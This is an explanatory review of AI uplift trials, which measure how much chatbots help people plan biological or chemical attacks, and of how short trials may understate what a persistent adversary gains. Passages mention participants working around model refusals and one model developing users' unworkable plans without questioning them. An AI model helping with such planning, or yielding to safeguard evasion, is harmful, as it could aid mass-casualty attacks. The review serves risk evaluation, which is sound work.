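# Short AI uplift trials and adversaries who learn with AI over months

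## What an uplift trial measures and whom its participants stand for

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. AI developers and government bodies use these trials to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

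Trial participants differ a good deal from the adversaries researchers worry about. A volunteer typically receives a fee and has a few hours to do a task that somebody else chose. An adversary is a person or group that wants to cause harm, chooses its own methods, helpers and timetable, and may have months. A patient adversary could use a chatbot as a tutor to learn a field from the beginning, practise, and work out why earlier attempts failed, which participants have no time to do in a trial that ends the same afternoon.

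Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with what they could do without it. Some use the word differently. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, use it only for a non-expert's greater ability to plan or carry out an attack with weapons of mass destruction. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for the gain from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because it implies a gain and a trial may find none.

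### How a trial works

Before recruiting, each research team decides who counts as a novice, a participant with little or no training in the field tested. Gupta and colleagues, whose volunteers wrote attack plans on paper, generally took people who had passed at least one college course in the relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. They reasoned that people with no science background could not act on a model's guidance and that experts could already manage without it. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants.

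Researchers then randomly choose which volunteers get the model. Volunteers differ in talent, schooling and experience with chatbots. With enough of them, random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the two groups, called arms, so any sizeable gap in results most likely comes from the model. In a trial with ten people per arm, one gifted volunteer can still change the result.

Both arms of an uplift trial can normally use the internet, but only one has the AI model. The other, the control arm, has internet access because an adversary without AI would still have a search engine. Giving the control arm internet access without AI has become harder, since search engines now mix AI-written answers into their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a set of reporting standards for safety tests, mentions trials that limit the control arm to the online resources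 of 2023.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a proxy task, which may be a written plan or harmless laboratory work that resembles the steps of something dangerous. The 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts both kinds of task as controlled studies of uplift, provided that researchers compare the model with existing tools such as internet search. Volunteers also lack an adversary's motive, so McCaslin and colleagues advise paying them an hourly rate, with bonuses for reaching milestones, so that they try about as hard as a determined adversary would.

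How much a model helps depends partly on the user's skill at elicitation, which means getting the best help the model can give through good questions, context, images and tools. Some participants do not know that they can send the model a photo of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, so some trials begin with a lesson in using AI.

Finally, experts grade the work blind, without knowing which arm it came from. To keep the grading blind, Gupta and colleagues had staff delete sentences in which a participant mentioned the model. Participants themselves cannot be blinded, because they know whether they are using a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues warn that their expectations of the AI may affect how they perform. Gupta and colleagues also told graders that the volunteers had worked under time pressure, while "an actual adversary might have weeks or months to prepare a plan", so a plan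 in terse bullet points could still earn a high mark for completeness. This allowance makes up for hurried writing but not for what the volunteers would have learned in those weeks.

### Counting the difference

Suppose 200 people who have never repaired a car each get four hours to replace a broken alternator. A hundred have a chatbot and the internet, and 20 succeed. The other hundred have only the internet, and 10 succeed. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Here it is 20% / 10% = 2, so the chatbot doubled a novice's chances. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The percentage-point difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, 20 − 10 = 10 points, so the chatbot produced ten additional repairs for every hundred people.

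Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it has no unit, so researchers can compare it across very different tasks. The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that case as a separate warning flag, because the model has made possible something that these people could not do before. But the ratio becomes unreliable well before the baseline reaches zero. If one person succeeds in the control arm and three succeed in the AI arm, the ratio is 3, although the arms differ by only two successes.

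If the volunteers had had only twenty minutes, almost all of them would have failed with or without the chatbot. This is called a floor effect, where a task is so hard for the time allowed that any difference between the arms is hidden. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes something close to this in a small trial that the developer ran before releasing the model Beam. The comparison group used another AI model, Kimi K3. One of its members scored 56 points, and the rest scored about ten points combined. The developer concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but scores that low would also be expected if the task was too hard for the time allowed.

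### Answers and learning

Uplift from answers is better performance because the model supplies the solution to the task at hand. Someone whose alternator fails can describe the noise to a chatbot, send a photograph, follow the instructions and drive away. If a friend's car breaks down a week later and the phone is at home, the same person may not know what to do. Uplift from learning is better performance because the person has gained knowledge or skill by working with the model. An example is someone who becomes a mechanic after a year of repairing cars with the chatbot's help, asking why as well as how and breaking a few things.

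Part of what the mechanic has gained is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice or demonstration and is hard to write down, such as how a bolt feels just before the thread strips. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) report that the strongest sceptics in the debate over AI and weapons regard such hands-on skill as the real obstacle for amateurs, and that text-based trials do not test it. Ho and Berg think the sceptics overstate its importance somewhat.

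To tell the two kinds of uplift apart, researchers need to measure both a person's assisted performance, with the model at hand, and the same person's unassisted performance after the model is taken away. The usual trial measures only assisted performance, so a higher score with AI does not establish that anyone has become more capable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes this point about AI trials in general. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If it does as well as the people using it, they may have done little more than pass its output along.

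Definitions of uplift often blur the difference between learning from AI and getting answers from it. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes uplift as raising a user to a higher level of knowledge or skill, which sounds like learning. But its participants could use ChatGPT while they worked, so they could have done well from its answers alone.

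Unassisted performance is the better sign that someone has learned, but an adversary can keep using the model unless the company closes the account. After several months, an adversary would have learned something and still have the model, and would presumably ask better questions and notice more of the wrong answers. A volunteer in a four-hour trial has the model but has learned almost nothing.

### Stand-ins for adversaries

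Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, so they must guess which traits of a terrorist matter and look for volunteers who share them. Students, professionals and subject experts stand in for the terrorists. Paskov and colleagues stress that these people differ systematically from real adversaries in motives, incentives and constraints, so an uplift estimate depends on how well the trial's design, incentives and framing of the task approximate the behaviour being studied.

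Adversaries also differ from one another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that a lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but is still short of expertise and practical ability. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. Insiders can get around checks and monitoring, which makes the model's safeguards less effective against them. States already have high capability and may gain little in relative terms, but a small gain added to specialist staff and good laboratories could matter more in absolute terms. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, but a single trial with undergraduates covers at most one.

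There are data on how long adversaries prepare. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis (Zhang, 2026), proposes six attributes for describing an adversary, including time horizon, prior knowledge and money. Its figures on planning time come from the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016 and has usable dates for 272 of its 1,360 cases. About 5% of the planning cycles lasted less than a day, and a quarter lasted up to 20 days. Half lasted more than 95 days, and the longest quarter lasted 286 days or more.

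These are terrorist plots of many kinds, and Zhang uses them only as a rough proxy for AI misuse. An attack that required the plotters to learn a science first would presumably take longer than most. Even in this mix of plots, a session of a few hours matches the preparation time of only about one plotter in twenty. Developers seldom specify how long their imagined attackers have to work. Among the twelve company safety policies that Zhang surveyed in April 2026, only the one from the coding company Magic does, giving its attacker three months.

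### Why the figure matters

Developers and governments use uplift results to judge whether a model helps people with basic training do serious harm, and so which safeguards it needs. After Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in one of four weapon domains, Amazon added targeted training data and updated its content filter before release, and a retest came out below the preset limits. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that kind of help, a decision Ho and Berg consider largely justified on uncertain evidence. Laws have also begun to rely on safety testing. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of frontier models, and statutes in New York and California that require developers to report theirs publicly.

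An uplift figure that is too low could lead a developer to release a model with weak safeguards. The mistake would be permanent for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall it. A figure that is too high would keep useful help from students and scientists.

A persistent adversary's gain from AI should be measured by comparing people who have worked with AI for months with people who have worked without it for equally long, because a determined person without AI also learns. Let A(t) be the success rate after time t with AI, and C(t) the rate after the same time without it. A short trial estimates the ratio A/C and the difference A − C at a few hours. The question is whether, and by how much, each estimate falls below its value at several months, which is the value that matters for a persistent adversary.

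The difference between the two groups' success rates and the ratio between them can change in opposite directions. Suppose the 200 novices from the alternator trial keep practising for six months, after which 80 of the hundred with a chatbot can do the repair and 60 of the hundred without. The difference has grown from 10 points to 20, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.33. The four-hour trial therefore understated the long-run gain in percentage points and overstated it as a ratio.

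There could also be no uplift by either measure. If 90 people in each arm could do the repair after six months, the chatbot would only have saved them time, and the short trial would have exaggerated its effect. People who let the model do the thinking might even learn less than those who had to struggle through a manual. Ho and Berg see possible errors in both directions even in laboratory trials. Measured uplift would be too low if the volunteers had too little time or persistence, and too high if the proxy task were easy or the trial provided an equipped laboratory that a real adversary would have to build.

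## Trials that last hours or days

Most trials of AI help with dangerous biology have given each participant between an afternoon and two working weeks. Reports give this time either as calendar time, the days or weeks from the start of the trial to the deadline, or as working time, the hours each person may spend on the task. The two are easy to confuse, and a trial can run for seven weeks but allow only 80 hours of work. Working time is the first thing to check when judging how much a participant could have learned.

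### Three hours with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, of whom 50 were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time. The biologists used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused.

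Each participant answered five written questions that together covered a biological attack from the first idea to the release. They worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The median time was 3.03 hours for biologists and 3.16 hours for students, and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. A virologist graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the marks. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer contained all the key steps. Completeness and innovation were scored on separate scales.

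With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. Participants with the model were no faster or more inventive, and they found the questions just as hard. On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 did as well as biologists without it.

None of these gains was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced them. OpenAI had compared many outcomes, which makes a fluke more likely, so it set a stricter standard for each comparison. If it had tested only total accuracy, that difference would have been significant. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was inconclusive. It also pointed out that the usual statistical tests guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more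 harm.

The biologists gained over three times as much accuracy as the students, but the two groups used different versions of the model, so the gap doesn't show that AI helps experts most. Students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the model's safeguards, and about 10% of their conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% for the biologists. The biologists also asked more detailed questions, and the trial can't show how much of the gap came from the model version and how much from the questions.

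OpenAI lists the five-hour limit among the study's weaknesses, since an attacker would have no such limit. Almost everyone finished with time to spare, though, so a longer session would probably have changed little on those questions. The limit had more effect on the choice of task, because each question had to be answerable in about half an hour. The company also gave each question a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan, and shuffled the order of the questions to cancel out any improvement during the session. These reasonable precautions also gave participants little chance to learn something in the first hour that would help them in the third, beyond getting better at searching and at questioning the model.

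### Eighty hours over seven weeks

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, gave people much more time and found no gain from AI. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. The suggested mix for a team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with AI models. The teams had seven weeks, but each member could spend at most 80 hours, which is two full-time weeks of work, or about 11 hours a week over the whole period.

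There were four scenarios, with attackers such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, labeled either "LLM A" or "LLM B". The result therefore depends on comparing eight plans from teams with an LLM to four from teams without one.

Four biology experts and four security experts rated each plan on a nine-point scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then took the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores, so that a plan that was very weak on either would score low overall. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37.

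Plans written with AI averaged 3.30 and plans written without it averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams using one of the models scored 0.12 points higher and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. The experts considered none of the plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with, but said they hadn't measured how far beyond.

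The estimate is very rough because there were so few teams. Dividing the 0.22-point gap by the reported t-value of 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45 points. With a sample this small, a 95% interval extends a little over two standard errors each way, so AI might have made the plans about 1.2 points worse or about 0.8 points better. The data are still consistent with a gain nearly as large as the one among OpenAI's biologists, which was measured on a scale of similar length.

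The members of a team mattered more than the AI. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario, all with AI access. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third team was expert at getting models to ignore their safeguards. It had the best score, 5.24, but fewer experts marked its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. The researchers read its chat logs and found that its skill with AI had contributed little. Its members had worked carefully through the academic literature and understood it. This is the clearest case in the two 2024 studies of people getting better at a task by learning over several weeks, and they learned mostly from published papers.

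Up to 80 hours with a chatbot did little for the other teams, partly because the chatbots often didn't give them the help they asked for. One model refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google. The other refused less often, but it gave its answers in small pieces that the teams had to check, and one team thought the checking might have cancelled out the benefit. An adversary using a model without safeguards would have spent those hours differently, so the study can't show how uplift grows with time spent on such a model.

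### What has changed since 2024

Both studies used models from mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test of virology questions with images. Experts average 22% on the test, and the model scored 57%.

Many developers now also give trial participants a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The OpenAI study gave such a model only to its biologists, and neither that model nor the standard one could browse the web or use other tools. Anthropic also gives participants web search and research tools. These changes bring trials closer to what a capable adversary could do and remove two reasons why the 2024 results may have been too low. They don't address the length of trials, which Anthropic has mostly kept at two to four days.

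Independent groups have run other kinds of trials. Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on computer-based biology tasks, and Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week laboratory trial.

### Planning trials in 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the safety testing of seven AI developers. The only trial it found of people planning a biological attack was Anthropic's. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute's summary gives the time limit in days, so it is unclear how many hours participants worked.

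Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes these trials among the biological tests that led the company to release Opus 4 with stricter protections. An assessment whose human trials lasted two days at most was therefore enough to raise concern, while RAND's study gave teams seven weeks and detected no uplift. The models and their safeguards probably explain the difference, since the 2025 participants had less time.

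### Protocols by biologists with doctorates

After applying those protections, Anthropic asked the harder question of whether a model could substantially boost a state weapons programme with moderate resources. It recruited people with doctorates to test this, so the results provide little evidence about novices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes two such trials. In the first, 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods. Some had Claude, and the rest had only the internet. The group with Claude scored about twice as high on average. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the result as a warning if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants succeeded completely. No participant did, and the graders did not agree that any plan was highly creative or likely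 to succeed. Since neither group had a clear success, the doubled average is a reason not to read a ratio of scores as a ratio of success rates.

Anthropic has repeated the second trial most. In it, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Deloitte designed the trial and its scoring. Graders use a 96-point list that includes 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

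In April 2026 Anthropic published results for three groups. Six participants had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Claude Mythos Preview. Each had 16 hours, spread over three days. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. The best had two critical failures. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the company stresses that even a perfect one would leave a lot of difficult laboratory work.

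Starting with 4.3 fatal mistakes instead of 6.6 would help an adversary who has months, because they could try the procedure, find out where it failed, ask the model what went wrong and try again, with fewer mistakes to work through. It wouldn't help somebody who gets a single attempt, since one fatal mistake is enough to fail. The trial ends with the first draft, so it can't show how quickly people would correct the remaining errors, or whether they could correct them at all.

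Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 critical failures, a quarter of the possible total, as an important sign of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 card, after further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the problems people have when they use a written protocol in a laboratory. The argument is sensible, and the company made it before publishing the Mythos Preview result, but that result, 4.3, would have met the earlier standard.

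The time allowed has also changed between rounds. Participants with Claude Opus 4 had two days and made 8.4 critical failures on average. Those with Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6, and those with the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6. Anthropic says some of the differences may come from the different conditions. Groups with more days made fewer failures, but each group also used a different model and consisted of different people. The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 groups both had 16 hours of work, so the extra day only spread those hours out. Perhaps a night's sleep between sessions helps, or perhaps ten people per group is too few to measure such differences.

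Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times without a human participant, the model-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. These versions had 4.0 critical failures on average, slightly fewer than the biologists' protocols, and their scores fell between the middle and the top sixth of the human results. This suggests that most of the gain was uplift from answers. The trial didn't test the biologists afterwards without the model, which would have shown whether this was the case.

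In another Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. All ten had the model, so there was no control arm. External experts judged how much the model had contributed and whether each plan could work. They found no plan that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. In several cases the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it.

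Weapons and virology specialists who tested the same model did better, and most of them arrived at plans they thought had only narrow gaps. Several said the model helps most where the user knows least. One warned that users might get this impression because they don't notice mistakes outside their own field. If so, learning to spot wrong answers is among the most useful things an adversary could gain from months of study, and 16 hours is too short to learn much of this. Anthropic calls its evaluations "bounded measurements of model capability under controlled conditions" and says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge.

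### Later trials and exercises in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes two new uplift trials but does not report how many hours participants worked in either. In the first, five teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a heavy user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical examination found serious gaps in every plan.

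In the second trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift over the internet-only group, and participants judged that the model had made up for expertise they lacked. But the internet-only group was so small that the comparison between the groups is fragile.

The most striking result in the June card came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored all three pairs with one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5.

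If the graders are right, the model cut more than three months of work to two days. But nobody did the work without AI, so the figure is based on the graders' opinion of how long it would have taken. It also estimates time saved, not uplift in final success. On the graders' average estimate, a control group would have finished the same work within four months, so a 16-hour comparison could exaggerate the uplift in final success, as in the car-repair example. Reaching the same point sooner would still help a persistent adversary by leaving more time for further attempts and giving the police less time to notice.

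Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a similar exercise with five biologists. This time the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical details the model had missed, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes. Anthropic now says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the trials take a lot of effort and are unlikely to change its assessment.

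In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the next card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The review quotes passages about two research scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz considers the improvement modest but doubts that this method would give advance warning if somebody found a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

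That doubt seems justified, partly because the participants were asked about a 16-hour deadline, and someone can be right that a task is impossible in 16 hours and still manage it in a month. The exercises also don't measure uplift as a controlled trial does. Everyone has the model, so graders or participants have to estimate how people would have done without it.

### Working hours and results

The table lists the working hours each trial allowed per person. A dash means the published description gives no figure. The trials use different scales, so their results can't be compared directly.

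| Trial | Participants | Working hours per person | Calendar time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, written questions | 50 biologists, 50 students | up to 5 (median about 3) | one session | accuracy up 0.88 (biologists) and 0.25 (students) out of 10, not significant |
| Mouton and colleagues, attack plans | 12 teams of three | up to 80 | 7 weeks | 3.30 with AI, 3.52 without, out of 9, not significant |
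| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, attack plans | groups of 8 to 10 | – | up to 2 days | with other tests, significant help to people with basic training not ruled out |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, virology protocol | biologists with doctorates | – | 2 days | 8.4 critical failures out of 18 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 10, plus 11 controls | 16 | 4 days | 5.6 critical failures |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, virology protocol | 10, plus 6 controls | 16 | 3 days | 6.6 critical failures |
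| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12, plus 6 controls | 16 | 3 days | 4.3 critical failures |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, new biological methods | 20 biologists | up to 20 | 3 days | about twice the control group's score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario | 10 biologists, no controls | up to 16 | – | no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
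| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, catastrophic scenario | 5 teams of three | – | – | no plan without critical gaps |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, chemistry | 7, plus 3 controls | – | – | significant uplift over controls |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, crop defence | 6 pairs, no controls | 16 | – | graders estimate 40 to 95 working days without AI |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, crop defence | 5 biologists with AI experts, no controls | 16 | – | generalists nearly matched specialists |
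| Mowshowitz, quoting the Claude Mythos 5.2 card | 16 in each of two scenarios | 16 | – | graders estimate 15 working days without AI |

Four of the 14 rows have no working hours, and two of those have no calendar time either. Published figures can also be hard to find. The Opus 4.6 card gives only the number of days for the virology trials, and the 16 hours appear two months later in the Mythos Preview card. Someone who read only the first card might have thought the four days allowed with Opus 4.5 meant twice as much work as the two days allowed with Opus 4, when the hours may have been much the same.

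The table also doesn't show longer trials finding more uplift. The trial with the most working hours found none, and some of the largest effects come from trials of 16 to 20 hours. But no two rows differ only in the hours allowed, and newer models, missing safeguards and different tasks could easily account for these results, so we can't conclude that time doesn't matter. Even the longest trial is short compared with a determined project. Someone who worked on an attack for 20 hours a week over three months would spend about 260 hours on it, more than three times RAND's limit and about 16 times the usual 16 hours.

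Most of the hours in the table are also upper limits on how long participants worked. OpenAI reported that its participants used about three of their five hours. For the other trials the limit is the only figure available, so a volunteer who gave up after six hours counts the same as one who worked for all 16.

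## How the task changes the result

In 2025 two research teams gave novices many of the same AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One team set biology questions and computer problems with time limits of up to 13 hours, and the novices with AI did far better than those without it. Hong and colleagues had novices do laboratory work for eight weeks, and AI made no significant difference to how many completed the main sequence of tasks. The longer trial probably found less uplift largely because its tasks were quite different.

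### Biology questions with and without AI

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the first trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful ends. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, ran the trial with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio.

The trial had 57 participants. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program. They usually did one long computer task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, so strictly speaking only this second part was an uplift trial.

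The material consisted of 210 questions and tasks in eight sets. Of these, one had the 13-hour limit and 168 had a 90-minute limit. At most two people attempted each written question.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control arm (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points, so novices with AI were closer to 3.5 times as accurate.

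The gap between the AI and control arms varied a lot from set to set. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. On one of three programming tasks they scored 78% with AI and 17% without it, while on another nobody in either arm scored, which is a floor effect. On the 13-hour task, the AI arm scored slightly lower than the control arm, 53% against 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain. That task was the longest, and the only one of the eight sets in which AI did not raise the average score.

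Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave everyone the key published paper and two hours to read it, so nobody had to search for it. Scale AI gives the same explanation in its summary. The explanation is plausible, but the task had other problems. Only 15 people attempted it, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

Four sets had scores from experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. Some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

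The models often did better without the novices. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. This suggests that the novices mostly passed on the models' answers and sometimes replaced good ones with worse ones. About 81% of them asked a model directly for an answer at least once, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices with AI clearly beat the models on one set of very hard questions, scoring 28% to the best model's 21%. This is weak evidence that people add something, because only one person attempted each question and some participants had found questions from the set posted in full online.

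Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure comes from software that labelled participants' notes on their work, so it is the share who didn't complain in those notes. The same software recorded a model refusal for 22% of the control group, who had no model, which suggests that its labels are rough. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, argues that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal. That is probably right for many of them, although Zhang and colleagues say refusals were not confined to the 13-hour task. On that task, the one closest to real misuse, two of the four models they ran alone refused most or all of the requests. An adversary asking for help with an actual weapon would presumably meet more refusals than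 these novices did.

### Questions with an answer and open goals

Suppose a test asks, "A car's battery light is on and the engine whines. Which of these five faults could be the cause?" A novice can copy this into a chatbot. The question's writer has already picked out the details that matter, used the right terms and made sure there is an answer. A novice with a faulty car has to do all of that alone, and may leave out the whine or include details that don't matter.

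A medical trial shows how much the task can change the result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient with symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Three chatbots from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. When people consulted the same chatbots in their own words, fewer than 34.5% of their answers included a relevant condition. People in the control arm, who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge, did better than people using any of the three chatbots.

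In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and people supplied more of it later in only seven of those. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer because they couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. On average a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions, and about a third were correct. Two people who described the same emergency in very similar words received opposite advice, and one was told to lie down in a dark room.

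These chatbots are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. But the same problem led to very different results depending on who described it. Similarly, Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology tests, using technical language a novice wouldn't know to use, so a model's high score is weak evidence of what a novice could get out of it.

An open goal also requires people to notice mistakes. When novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' trial said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident wrong answer loses one mark in a test, but it can waste weeks in a project because later steps depend on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers might deter malicious users better than refusals do, although they didn't test this. There is also some evidence that AI can help people catch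 mistakes. Participants' notes mentioned correcting a serious error more often when they had AI, by an estimated 37 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 67.

People with an open goal also have to recover from failure, which a one-shot question doesn't require. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a three-day procedure with harmless materials. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, so the risk ratio fell from 3 to 1.33. With so few people the fall could easily be chance, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck, but the ratio in the alternator example also shrank with practice.

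### Written plans and execution

Most of the trials in the previous section ended with a written plan or protocol. In the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers got instructions from an earlier version of ChatGPT to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had none. This happened often enough that the researchers called it the "red-button problem". A grader might well miss such a mistake in a written protocol, but a volunteer at the bench can't carry out the step.

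Completing every step doesn't guarantee the right product. Seven of the ten volunteers eventually got through all three days, but an analysis found the intended protein in samples from only five of them. Of the other two, one had used ChatGPT and one hadn't, so counting everyone who finished as successful would have overstated both groups' success.

None of these trials had the same people write a plan and then carry it out, so nobody knows how much of an improvement on paper carries over to laboratory work. Comparing separate trials suggests that much of it can be lost. Novices gained about 12 percentage points on Zhang and colleagues' questions but showed no measurable gain on Hong and colleagues' main sequence of laboratory tasks. However, very few people in either arm completed that sequence, so the trial could have missed a real gain. The two trials also differed in participants and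 in how they measured success.

An adversary's goal would be open-ended, but much of the daily work would consist of specific questions with right and wrong answers. As the adversary asked better questions over several months, their results would presumably look more like those of Zhang and colleagues' novices and less like those of the people in the medical trial. This is one reason to think that results on open-ended tasks lasting a few hours understate what a persistent adversary can get from a model.

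### Other choices that push the estimate up or down

Researchers also make many smaller choices about the task. Nobody appears to have varied any of the choices below within a trial to measure the effect, so the directions of the effects in the table come mostly from reasoning. A dash means there isn't even an indirect measurement.

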